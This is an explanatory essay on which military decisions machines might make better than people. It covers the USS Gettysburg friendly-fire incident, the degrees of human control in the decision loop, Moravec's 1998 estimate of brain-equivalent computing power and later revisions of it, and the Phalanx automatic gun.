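# Military decisions that machines may make better than people, and when machines will match human intelligence

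## Military decisions and what it means for a machine to match a human

Military decision-making means finding out what an opponent is doing, choosing a response and carrying it out. Since the late 1990s some military writers have argued that machines will overtake people at this work, first at detecting threats and later at planning and strategy. Many took their dates from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain. The argument covers several quite different decisions, and "match" has more than one meaning in it. A machine may be better than any officer at one military task and poor at another, and it may equal a brain in computing power without being able to do either task.

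### The levels of war and the decision cycle

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is approaching a warship. The captain has to identify it and decide whether to fire. This is a decision at the tactical level of war, which covers single engagements. The operational level covers the campaign that links those engagements, including which other ships and aircraft are in the area and in what order they attack and defend. Choosing the campaign's political purpose, such as keeping a trade route open, is a strategic decision. The levels affect one another. A careless campaign plan can leave the captain unsure whose aircraft are nearby, and a captain who shoots down an airliner can change the politics of the war.

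The captain's work follows a repeating sequence that armed forces call the OODA loop, devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act. The captain observes the radar contact, then orients by working out what it is likely to be, given its speed and course, the friendly aircraft due back and the attacks of the past few hours. Then the captain decides, the crew acts, and the sequence begins again because the aircraft has moved. A side that completes the cycle faster than its opponent acts on fresher information, so people who argue for using machines emphasize speed, though speed helps much less if the orientation is wrong.

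This happened to the US Navy on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in the Red Sea at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the night using the Navy's investigation. Two systems that aid observation had been failing for weeks: Identification Friend or Foe, which recognises friendly aircraft, and Link 16, the network through which ships and fighters exchange data. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and the sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was down.

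Orientation failed next. The crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, tagged the two jets as "unknown", and mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been firing at the fleet. The captain decided to shoot, and the crew fired both missiles within about a minute. The cycle should have restarted when a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

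### Four tasks

*Detecting and identifying a threat* means noticing a hostile object or act in the data and telling it apart from harmless ones. At sea the information comes mostly from instruments and includes an object's position, height and speed, and whether it sends a coded reply. Time is short. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives 100 seconds after it appears 30 kilometres away, though a slow drone may allow several minutes. Whether something is a threat is a matter of fact, and people usually find out afterwards. The two jets were American, whatever anyone on the cruiser believed. Engineers can therefore collect thousands of past contacts, label each one correctly, and score a machine on the threats it misses and on its false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that it wrongly reports as threats.

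All this is easier over open water than on land. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, contrasts the uncluttered, fairly predictable sky with a street in a city at war. A child crouching by the road there could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Identifying a threat then means inferring an intention, which no sensor measures, and the correct label for the training data may never be known.

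*Controlling a fast engagement* means choosing weapons, timing and manoeuvres once the fight has begun. The information is narrower still, mainly the positions and speeds of a few objects and the state of one's own weapons, and there are only seconds to decide. The crew of the second Super Hornet saw the missile turn towards them, lit the afterburners and prepared to eject. The pilot asked for one more second, saw the missile's motor burn out, and stayed in the aircraft. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Feedback on such decisions is quick and clear, and simulators can repeat them millions of times because the physics of flight is well understood. But the score covers only how well the engagement is handled, not whether it should have happened, and the missile that hit the first jet worked as a missile should.

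*Planning courses of action* usually takes hours or days, or less if the enemy moves early. A course of action is a complete option for a military task that states which forces do what, where and when. Planners know a lot about their own side but much less about the enemy, whose reactions they have to assume. On 21 December, the carrier's air wing had an air defence brief that the responsible commander had not fully approved and that did not reach every unit. The cruiser Gettysburg, which was central to protecting the group from air attack, took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. When the Houthis hit back sooner than expected, commanders switched strike jets to defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who raised it with superiors.

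It is harder to establish whether the plan was good than whether a jet was friendly. Investigators can discover that a document did not circulate, but they cannot rerun the same night under a different plan. A war game can simulate that night, but its results are only as good as its assumptions about the Houthis.

*Choosing strategy* is even further from having a clear answer. In the example, the strategic question is whether to strike Yemen at all, to what end, and at what cost. The decision depends on what other governments and armed groups want and how much they will endure, which they have every reason to conceal. Leaders may have months to think, or only hours in a crisis. People disagree for decades afterwards about whether the choice was right, because nobody saw the alternative and no two wars are similar enough to count as repeated trials. There is therefore no agreed score for training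 a machine to choose strategy.

The tasks do not correspond neatly to the levels of war. Staffs plan at every level, and a strategic decision may depend on a detection task, such as using radar to watch for nuclear missiles.

A decision can also be called "right" either because things turned out well or because the choice was sound given what the decider could know. The Navy's investigators used the second standard to condemn the Gettysburg's captain: TWZ reports that they found the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available. Ramos describes a decision that seems sound by that standard, because every input agreed, but turned out badly. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, the platoon's snipers reported enemy movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they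 engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A test based only on outcomes would mark the two commanders alike, so a fair test of a person or a machine needs enough cases for luck to even out. It is possible to get that many cases for identifying aircraft, but not for strategy.

### Advice, approval and supervision

A machine can help with any of these tasks while a person makes the final decision. Software that recommends decisions in this way is called a decision-support system. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early ones relied on elaborate decision trees that experts built by hand, while developers now train the software on large amounts of data. In the observing and orienting steps, it picks objects out of images and signals and merges scattered reports into one picture. In the deciding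 step, it can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. The person deciding is formally free to ignore the ranking, but Wood and colleagues also report worries that the system's framing of the options crowds out careful thought and that people rely too heavily on automated advice.

Three common phrases describe how much control a person keeps over the decision cycle, or "loop". With a human *in the loop*, the ship's system may track the aircraft and propose a shot, but it fires only if the captain approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system fires on its own while the captain watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the captain switches the system on and it selects and engages targets without further intervention. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* cites Project Maven as an example of a human in the loop. The Pentagon programme used machine learning to find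 Islamic State targets in drone imagery and passed them to people.

The less time a supervisor has to intervene, the less useful the right to intervene is. Against the missile that arrives in 100 seconds, a supervisor has less than 100 seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and stop it. In the Red Sea, five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, three times as long as that missile takes to arrive.

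Official language is looser than these definitions. The American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its "semi-autonomous" category is usually treated as equivalent to "in the loop". But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the category includes weapons that engage a group of targets an operator has selected, so no one has to approve each shot. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean manual control, and American policy does not prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop. Yet a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the same directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The two accounts are consistent only if "in the loop" includes the person who decided to use the weapon. Below, the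 phrase has the strict meaning that a person must approve each action before the machine takes it.

Even under the strict meaning, a human is in the loop if software has already labelled the aircraft hostile and the captain has ten seconds to agree. But the machine has then done the identifying, the step that the Gettysburg's crew got wrong. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new text should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone that hits them.

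### Three senses of "match"

A computer reaches hardware parity when it can perform as much computation as researchers estimate a human brain performs. A machine reaches performance parity when it does a specified task as well as a specified group of people. Human-level machine intelligence means that machines can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though authors word the definition differently.

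Chess shows that a machine can reach one of these without the others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a chess program on an ordinary phone now plays better than any human, which exceeds performance parity on that one task. The phone does this without hardware parity, because its processor does far less computing than Moravec attributed to a brain. The program also cannot tell a fighter from a missile or write a letter, so it does not have human-level intelligence. Conversely, a weather-forecasting supercomputer that exceeds the estimate for a brain has hardware parity but cannot play chess until someone gives it a program.

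We therefore can't infer from the date of hardware parity when machines will match commanders at any task without a further argument connecting computing power to skill. Success at one military task also doesn't establish success at the others, since each of the four can reach performance parity in a different year. Human-level machine intelligence would bring parity on most of them together, but the words "nearly all" allow exceptions, and strategy might be one.

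The term "artificial intelligence" adds to the confusion because its definitions vary widely, as Wood and colleagues show. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, required "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". Wood and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition, which covers engineered systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and that learn from data and improve their own behaviour. A program trained to sort aircraft from missiles could meet Floridi's definition and still fall far short of Newell and Simon's standard. A headline that "AI" has beaten officers at some task may be true of such a program.

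### Which humans

A claim of performance parity must also state which people the machine is being compared with, because the choice can reverse the result. The Gettysburg's crew had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's strike group, and their equipment was failing. A machine that held its fire that night would have done better than they did, but this would show little about how it compares with a practised crew whose instruments work. The investigators' finding implies that a better captain, with the same information, would not have fired. For a navy deciding what to install on all its ships, the average operator may still be the relevant standard, because most watches do not have the best expert on duty.

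The comparison should also give the machine and the human the same inputs. A machine connected to the cruiser's faulty identification system would have received the same missing or stale replies. It might have detected the fault sooner, or it might have treated a friendly jet's missing reply as proof of hostility. Only a test under those conditions would show which.

Matching a whole staff is different from matching any one of its members. The carrier's strike group got its first sign that something was badly wrong from its military lawyer, who saw friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. The correct identification did not reach the people firing in time. A machine that reads every feed at once might outperform such a staff because it never loses a message, even if it judges aircraft no better than the lawyer did. In planning, a staff's advantage is the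 range of specialists it can draw on, so a program that plans better than a single officer has not yet matched a headquarters.

For anyone who proposes to take the human out of the loop, the relevant comparison is between the machine alone and a person using a machine, since almost every modern captain uses one. Machines can hinder a captain as well as help. In the Gettysburg's case, the Navy traced part of the identification trouble to software in the Aegis combat system that affected other ships as well. Ramos thinks that software which merged the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, and would still leave the decision to fire with a person. In chess, strong players working with programs could beat programs playing alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory, but the human partner contributed less and less as the programs improved.

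## Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain

Hans Moravec built robots that steer by camera at Carnegie Mellon University, and his estimate grew out of that work. A robot crossing a room has to find edges and movement in a stream of images, and by the 1990s he knew roughly how many computer instructions this takes. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does much the same job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used this comparison to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and predicted that cheap computers would have that much power in the 2020s. This date is only for hardware. Predicting when machines would outthink officers takes a further argument, which Moravec also offered, but with less evidence.

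### From the retina to the brain

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. One instruction is a basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result. Researchers had learned from thirty years of work on computer vision what a program could do with a given number of MIPS. A program could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow complex grey patches with 10, as smart bombs and cruise missiles did, and follow a road with 100.

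A million nerve fibres run from the human retina into the brain. Each reports on its own patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

which is 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, at about 100,000 times the size of the retina. If the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does, the whole needs 1,000 × 100,000, or 100 million MIPS. That is 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions a second.

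The ratio of brain size to retina size is rough. The paper describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume is therefore at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times larger. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American a year later, Moravec counted only the tenth of a millimetre of the retina that holds the image-processing circuitry. He put the weight of that layer at 0.02 grams, got a ratio of 75,000, and rounded the resulting estimate back up to 100 million MIPS.

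Moravec's total allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the retina is typical of the brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (December 2000), he called scaling up from the retina "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

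Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each stores one byte, the total is 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS (million instructions per second) in his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Computer buyers had long preferred the same ratio, and he took the agreement as support for his estimates.

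### The Deep Blue check

Moravec also tested the figure using chess. In its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on special chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 200 million × 16,000 instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS, to keep up with it. This is a thirtieth of the figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal at chess, Moravec reasoned that the two figures were consistent if Kasparov could apply his brainpower to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he considered this plausible.

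Nobody had measured that efficiency. If Kasparov's was one in 300, the same match would imply a brain of about a billion MIPS, and if it was one in three, about 10 million. Both efficiencies seem as plausible as one in 30. The chess result fits Moravec's figure, but it also fits figures ten times higher or lower, so it adds little to the retina calculation.

### The $1,000 condition

The largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the target. Moravec did not expect anyone to use them to imitate human intelligence, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists wanted them for physics, and people were already available to do human work. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

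To estimate when computers would match the brain, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought in 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. That amount doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He extended the curve and expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec's forecast can be checked against a price he quoted in 1999, $1,600 for an Apple iBook laptop that delivered a little over 500 MIPS. That is about 300 MIPS per $1,000. The target was some 320,000 times higher, which takes just over 18 doublings. Power would reach it in 2017 if it doubled every year, in 2026 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2036 if it doubled every two years. His forecast of "the 2020s" thus allowed for slower growth than the yearly doubling he had just measured. He also allowed for slower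 growth in Scientific American, without explaining why, when he wrote that a millionfold gap would take 30 or 40 years to close "at the present pace", although a million is only 20 doublings.

Moravec's earlier predictions had failed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts that in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second by comparing its switching with that of computer circuits. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, again predicted that a millionfold gap would close in ten years. No government paid for such a project. By the mid-1980s he had raised the brain figure to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. His 1998 forecast raised the figure to 10¹⁴ and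 lowered the price to $1,000, but the date hardly moved because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected. The later forecasts were also better founded because they relied on people continuing to buy personal computers rather than on a political decision.

### From hardware to intelligence

Moravec gave a separate, later date for intelligence itself. In the 1998 paper he predicted that machines would match people at everything within about half a century. The subtitle of *Rise of the Robots* gives the date as 2050, but in the text he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and robots that surpass people "well before 2050". The article describes four generations of robot. A lizard-like machine of 5,000 MIPS would do simple chores by 2010. A mouse-like one of 100,000 MIPS would learn from reward and punishment, and a monkey-like one of 5 million MIPS would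 rehearse its actions in simulation. The last, with 100 million MIPS, would reason. Because adding each layer of ability takes time, this scheme puts human-level intelligence ten or twenty years after the hardware for it becomes affordable. In a 1998 reply to a critic, however, he spoke of "AI around 2020". Van Joolen and other military writers who built on his dates had to choose between them.

Moravec links hardware to intelligence by claiming that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. By his account, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, because the field used falling hardware prices to give more people computers rather than to buy faster ones, and progress was poor. After 1990 the power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country.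 The timing fits his claim, but methods also improved in those years, and programs had more examples to learn from.

The paper's best-known passage compares advancing computers to a flood. Moravec imagined a landscape in which higher ground stands for tasks people do better. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people on the peaks. People are best at the tasks on the peaks because survival depended on them for so long. Computers are universal machines, so their potential extends evenly over every task, like rising water. The water began to cover the lowlands about half a century before the paper, driving out human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills.

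Machines can therefore match people early at admired feats such as chess, but they take longest to match what a child does without thinking. Moravec did not say where command in war belongs in this order, and its place is not obvious. Calculating a supply schedule belongs near the start, and guessing what an enemy commander intends belongs near the end. Telling a fighter from a missile by eye depends on recognition, and he thought people were still far ahead at that. Moravec's account therefore does not by itself support the order in which military writers expected machines to advance, with detection first and strategy last.

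### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The journal published comments on the paper together with Moravec's replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that a lack of computing power was holding AI back. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision and speech, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told about the world. If they were right, faster machines would help them little. Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought. Most human skill is unconscious, he wrote, and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

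Hanson asked whether those terabytes would also arrive at the speed of hardware. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but held that under current conditions computing power limited progress. In his model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations succeed in year 20, when yearly doubling has brought each workstation to 100 million MIPS. If the funders dismiss all but ten and spend the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, though he doubted ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model still lacked the number of trials needed and the cost of each. He was right, because without those numbers the model only gives the date when the hardware will be ready.

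Later developments partly support Moravec. Programs now get most of their knowledge through training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes training as turning computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Greater computing power did bring greater knowledge, but it also required data. Hanson's objection still holds for strategy, which has neither repeated trials nor an agreed score.

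Włodzisław Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, objected in the same commentary that speed is "just one necessary condition" and that a machine also needs the right structure. The Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its computers would make each second, but it achieved little. Duch wrote that structure is fairly simple in chess, harder in Go and harder still in everyday thinking. Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence with a brain a thousand times smaller than ours, when computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. The example shows that scale is necessary, which Duch had not denied. But elephants lack human intelligence even though their brains are about three times as heavy as ours, which suggests that scale is not enough.

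### Is the figure right?

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, questioned Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS in the commentary. The retina is flat, highly optimised and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute more in the same space. Sandberg also preferred to scale from the retina to the brain by number of neurons. With 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons in the brain and 10⁸ in the retina, the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, far below Moravec's 100,000. Sandberg concluded that the estimate "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small".

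The arithmetic gives the opposite result. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, so by Sandberg's ratio Moravec's figure is ten to a hundred times too large. Moravec had himself reached 10 million MIPS in the 1980s, when he also scaled by neuron count.

In his reply, Moravec did not mention the slip. He defended his use of volume by arguing that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. One neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He conceded that the retina might do more computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, making his figure too high, or less, making it too low.

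Sandberg's second estimate was 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The estimate treats the cortex as about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each, with every column linked to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. Sandberg assumed 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal. The calculation began with 30 billion cortical cells, which make 3 × 10⁸ columns, but Sandberg rounded this down to 10⁸. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the unrounded number would have made the estimate nine times as high. Moravec objected to the whole approach. He argued that counting signals measures the brain's activity, whereas "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

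Another commentator, Paul Hughes, complained that Moravec had ignored microtubules, fine structures inside each neuron that might also compute. Moravec's method has an advantage here because it starts from what the whole retina accomplishes. He could answer that his total already includes any mechanism that contributes to the retina's work, unless the retina produces results that no one yet suspects.

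### Later estimates of the brain's computation

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the fullest later survey, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The survey uses a different unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

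The survey relies mainly on counting the brain's mechanisms, as Sandberg's second estimate did. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal, enough to cover its effect and some simple models of learning, and so estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Deciding when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires adds a number of operations in the same range. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 per cent.

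Carlsmith compares estimating the computing power needed to match the brain to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying a single existing bridge. Counting its bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. Moravec's figure is also based on one working example, so it shows that a certain amount of computing power would be enough, but not that this much is needed.

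Carlsmith gives less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because its work may be harder than Moravec assumed. Some neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond need much more computation than a simple edge detector, which Carlsmith treats as weak evidence for a higher figure. In a similar result for the cortex, Beniaguev and co-workers needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron. Carlsmith estimates that running such a network would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each cell, or 2 × 10²¹ for a whole brain, but notes that a smaller network might do as well.

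Much higher estimates are usually for a different task, *simulating* a brain in detail. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain down to individual neurons' signals would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. Simulating the cells' electrical behaviour in detail would take 10²², and simulating their chemistry 10²⁵. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts, reproduces these figures and has also made its own estimate from the brain's capacity to move information. That estimate is between 10¹⁶ and about 3 × 10¹⁷ if brains need computation and communication in the same proportion as computers do, which the group had not investigated.

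### How an error in the figure moves the date

These estimates differ by many factors of ten, but this changes the date only modestly because computing power grows exponentially. A tenfold increase in the estimate requires 3.3 more doublings, which delays the date by 3.3 years if power per dollar doubles every year, or 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. The table shows how far each estimate would move Moravec's date, provisionally counting one floating-point operation as one instruction.

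| Estimate | Operations a second | Shift if power doubles yearly | Shift if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, by neuron count | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 3 to 7 years earlier | 7 to 13 years earlier |
| Moravec, by volume | 10¹⁴ | none | none |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 3 years later | 7 years later |
| Sandberg, by cortical columns | 10¹⁶ | 7 years later | 13 years later |
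| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 10 years later | 20 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons' signals | 10¹⁸ | 13 years later | 27 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 37 years later | 73 years later |

The pace of doubling affects the date more than most of the disagreements about the brain do. Starting from the iBook's 300 MIPS per $1,000, a doubling time of two years instead of one delays the date by 18 years. At the faster pace, the brain figure would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 to cause the same delay. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, reported that the price of computing was falling about tenfold every four years, which means a doubling roughly every 14 months. That is a little slower than Moravec's yearly rate but faster than the allowance built into his forecast. At that rate, starting from the iBook, computers would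 match the brain in 2021.

### What $1,000 buys

Comparing Moravec's estimate with hardware rated in FLOPs requires converting it from MIPS. MIPS measure instructions of every kind, including those that move data or choose the next step, and the rating depends on the test program. FLOPs measure only arithmetic. A graphics processor reaches enormous FLOP ratings because it performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, but it cannot run arbitrary programs nearly that fast. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* uses a rule that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to past computers, in which millions of FLOPs a second equal 2.3 times MIPS to the power 0.89. This converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs a second. The rule is based on general-purpose machines, so it is only a rough guide for specialised chips.

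According to Carlsmith, a V100, an Nvidia processor for data centres, cost about $10,000 in 2020 and did some 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, or 10¹³ for each $1,000. At Grace's rate of improvement, $1,000 would buy the converted target around 2022 and a full 10¹⁴ in 2024. Retail hardware roughly fits these dates. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, at $999 in January 2025, with a rated peak of about 5.6 × 10¹³ single-precision FLOPs a second and more at the lower precision that many AI models use. Inflation makes the target easier to reach, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 by 2025.

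Moravec's forecast was good when judged by arithmetic per dollar. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ would put the date near the end of the 2020s, still within Moravec's range. The top of Carlsmith's main range would put it well into the 2030s.

The result is less impressive by Moravec's own definition, which rated every machine by the general-purpose computer that could imitate it. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, does about 320,000 MIPS, roughly 300 times too few to match his estimate for the brain. The cheap arithmetic came from specialised chips instead. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had anticipated something similar in the 1998 commentary, suggesting that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's chess power and serve other purposes too. Moravec thought the advantage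 of special hardware might be fleeting because ordinary processors tend to catch up, but they have not done so for the arithmetic in neural networks.

He was also wrong about memory. He predicted in his abstract that cheap machines would have the necessary memory as well as the speed, and he put the memory needed at 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less. Hard disks can store 100 terabytes for a price not far above his limit, but he based his ratio of a megabyte per MIPS on a computer that can run through its whole memory in about a second, and disks take hours. Carlsmith warns that memory, and the speed at which a machine can reach it, may be the real constraint on matching a brain. No one knows how much of the brain's storage a program would need, so the shortfall may matter less than its size suggests.

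### Running a model and training one

Large computers passed Moravec's figure well before cheap ones. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, does 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second, thousands of times his estimate for a brain. Speed alone did not make it intelligent, because someone also has to produce the software. For a modern AI system, this means training, which takes far more computation than use. According to Carlsmith, ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

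A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, which is about a billion seconds. A $1,000 machine that performs 10¹⁴ a second would need about 300 years to do the same. So even a home computer fast enough to run a human-level program would be far too slow to train one, unless the program could learn from far less experience than people do. Current methods generally need more experience than people do.

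Moravec anticipated part of this. He wrote that animals learn individually, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned into every other. He expected "decoupling training from use", in which factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside the robot, would work through large sets of examples, and the maker would load the results into many modest machines. That ratio was sensible, since a factory computer a thousand times faster than his 10¹⁴ operations per second would complete the 10²⁴ operations in just under four months.

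Moravec did not apply this to his price condition. He had ruled out supercomputers for AI because a machine worth tens of millions of dollars would be doing the work of one person. When another commentator, David Villa, asked why no one should spend the money anyway, Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay. But a trained model can do the work of as many people as there are copies of it, and the developer pays for the training only once. By 2020, a source that Carlsmith quotes put the cost of training a leading system at up to $100 million. The $1,000 threshold is therefore useful for estimating when an army can put a capable program into every vehicle, but of little use for estimating when the first such program will exist. That depends on the largest computer anyone will pay for and on whether there is suitable material to train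 the program with.

That material is easy to produce for some tasks. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from 4.9 million games against itself, which was possible because a computer can play out a game and score it without error. An air force can simulate dogfights in much the same way, but no amount of hardware can provide a comparable number of wars to learn from.

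## The case that machines will outpace human commanders

Military writers who expect machines to outpace human commanders base this mostly on the conditions of war rather than on estimates of computing power. They argue that weapons leave people too little time to decide, that sensors collect more than people can read, and that people judge badly when tired or frightened. They also argue that an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that does not. These arguments are independent and apply to different decisions.

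### Speed and the automatic gun

Suppose a missile skims the sea 3 metres up at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. The curve of the earth hides it from a radar 20 metres above the water until it is about 25 kilometres away. From there it reaches the ship in

25,000 metres ÷ 700 metres a second ≈ 36 seconds.

The captain has much less than 36 seconds to decide. If the ship's defending missile also flies at 700 metres a second and has to hit the attacker at least 5 kilometres out, it must launch within about 21 seconds of the first sighting, because the attacker reaches that point after about 29 seconds and the defending missile needs 7 seconds to get there. If the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm that the object is real and plot its course, 11 seconds remain for identifying it, deciding and giving the order. Against an attacker twice as fast, the ship would have only 7 seconds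 to launch, which is less than the radar takes. Practice can save a crew a second or two, while a computer can do its part of the work in a fraction of a second.

Navies acted on this reasoning decades ago. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a 20-millimetre rotary gun with its own radars, on the carrier Coral Sea in 1980. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the steps the gun carries out by itself, from search and threat evaluation to firing, kill assessment and cease fire. One radar sweeps for approaching objects, and the computer works out from each object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship. If it does, a second radar locks on, and the gun fires when the target comes within range. The second radar tracks the shells as well as the target so that the computer can correct the aim. Once the system detects that the target is gone, it stops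 firing and resumes searching.

The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). If it opens fire on a missile 2 kilometres away that is approaching at 700 metres a second, it can fire about 215 rounds before the missile arrives less than three seconds later, which is too little time for a person to approve each burst. Raytheon, the manufacturer, lists missiles faster than twice the speed of sound among the gun's test targets. Kunstmann (2025), writing for the Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, says the gun is designed to respond faster than people can react.

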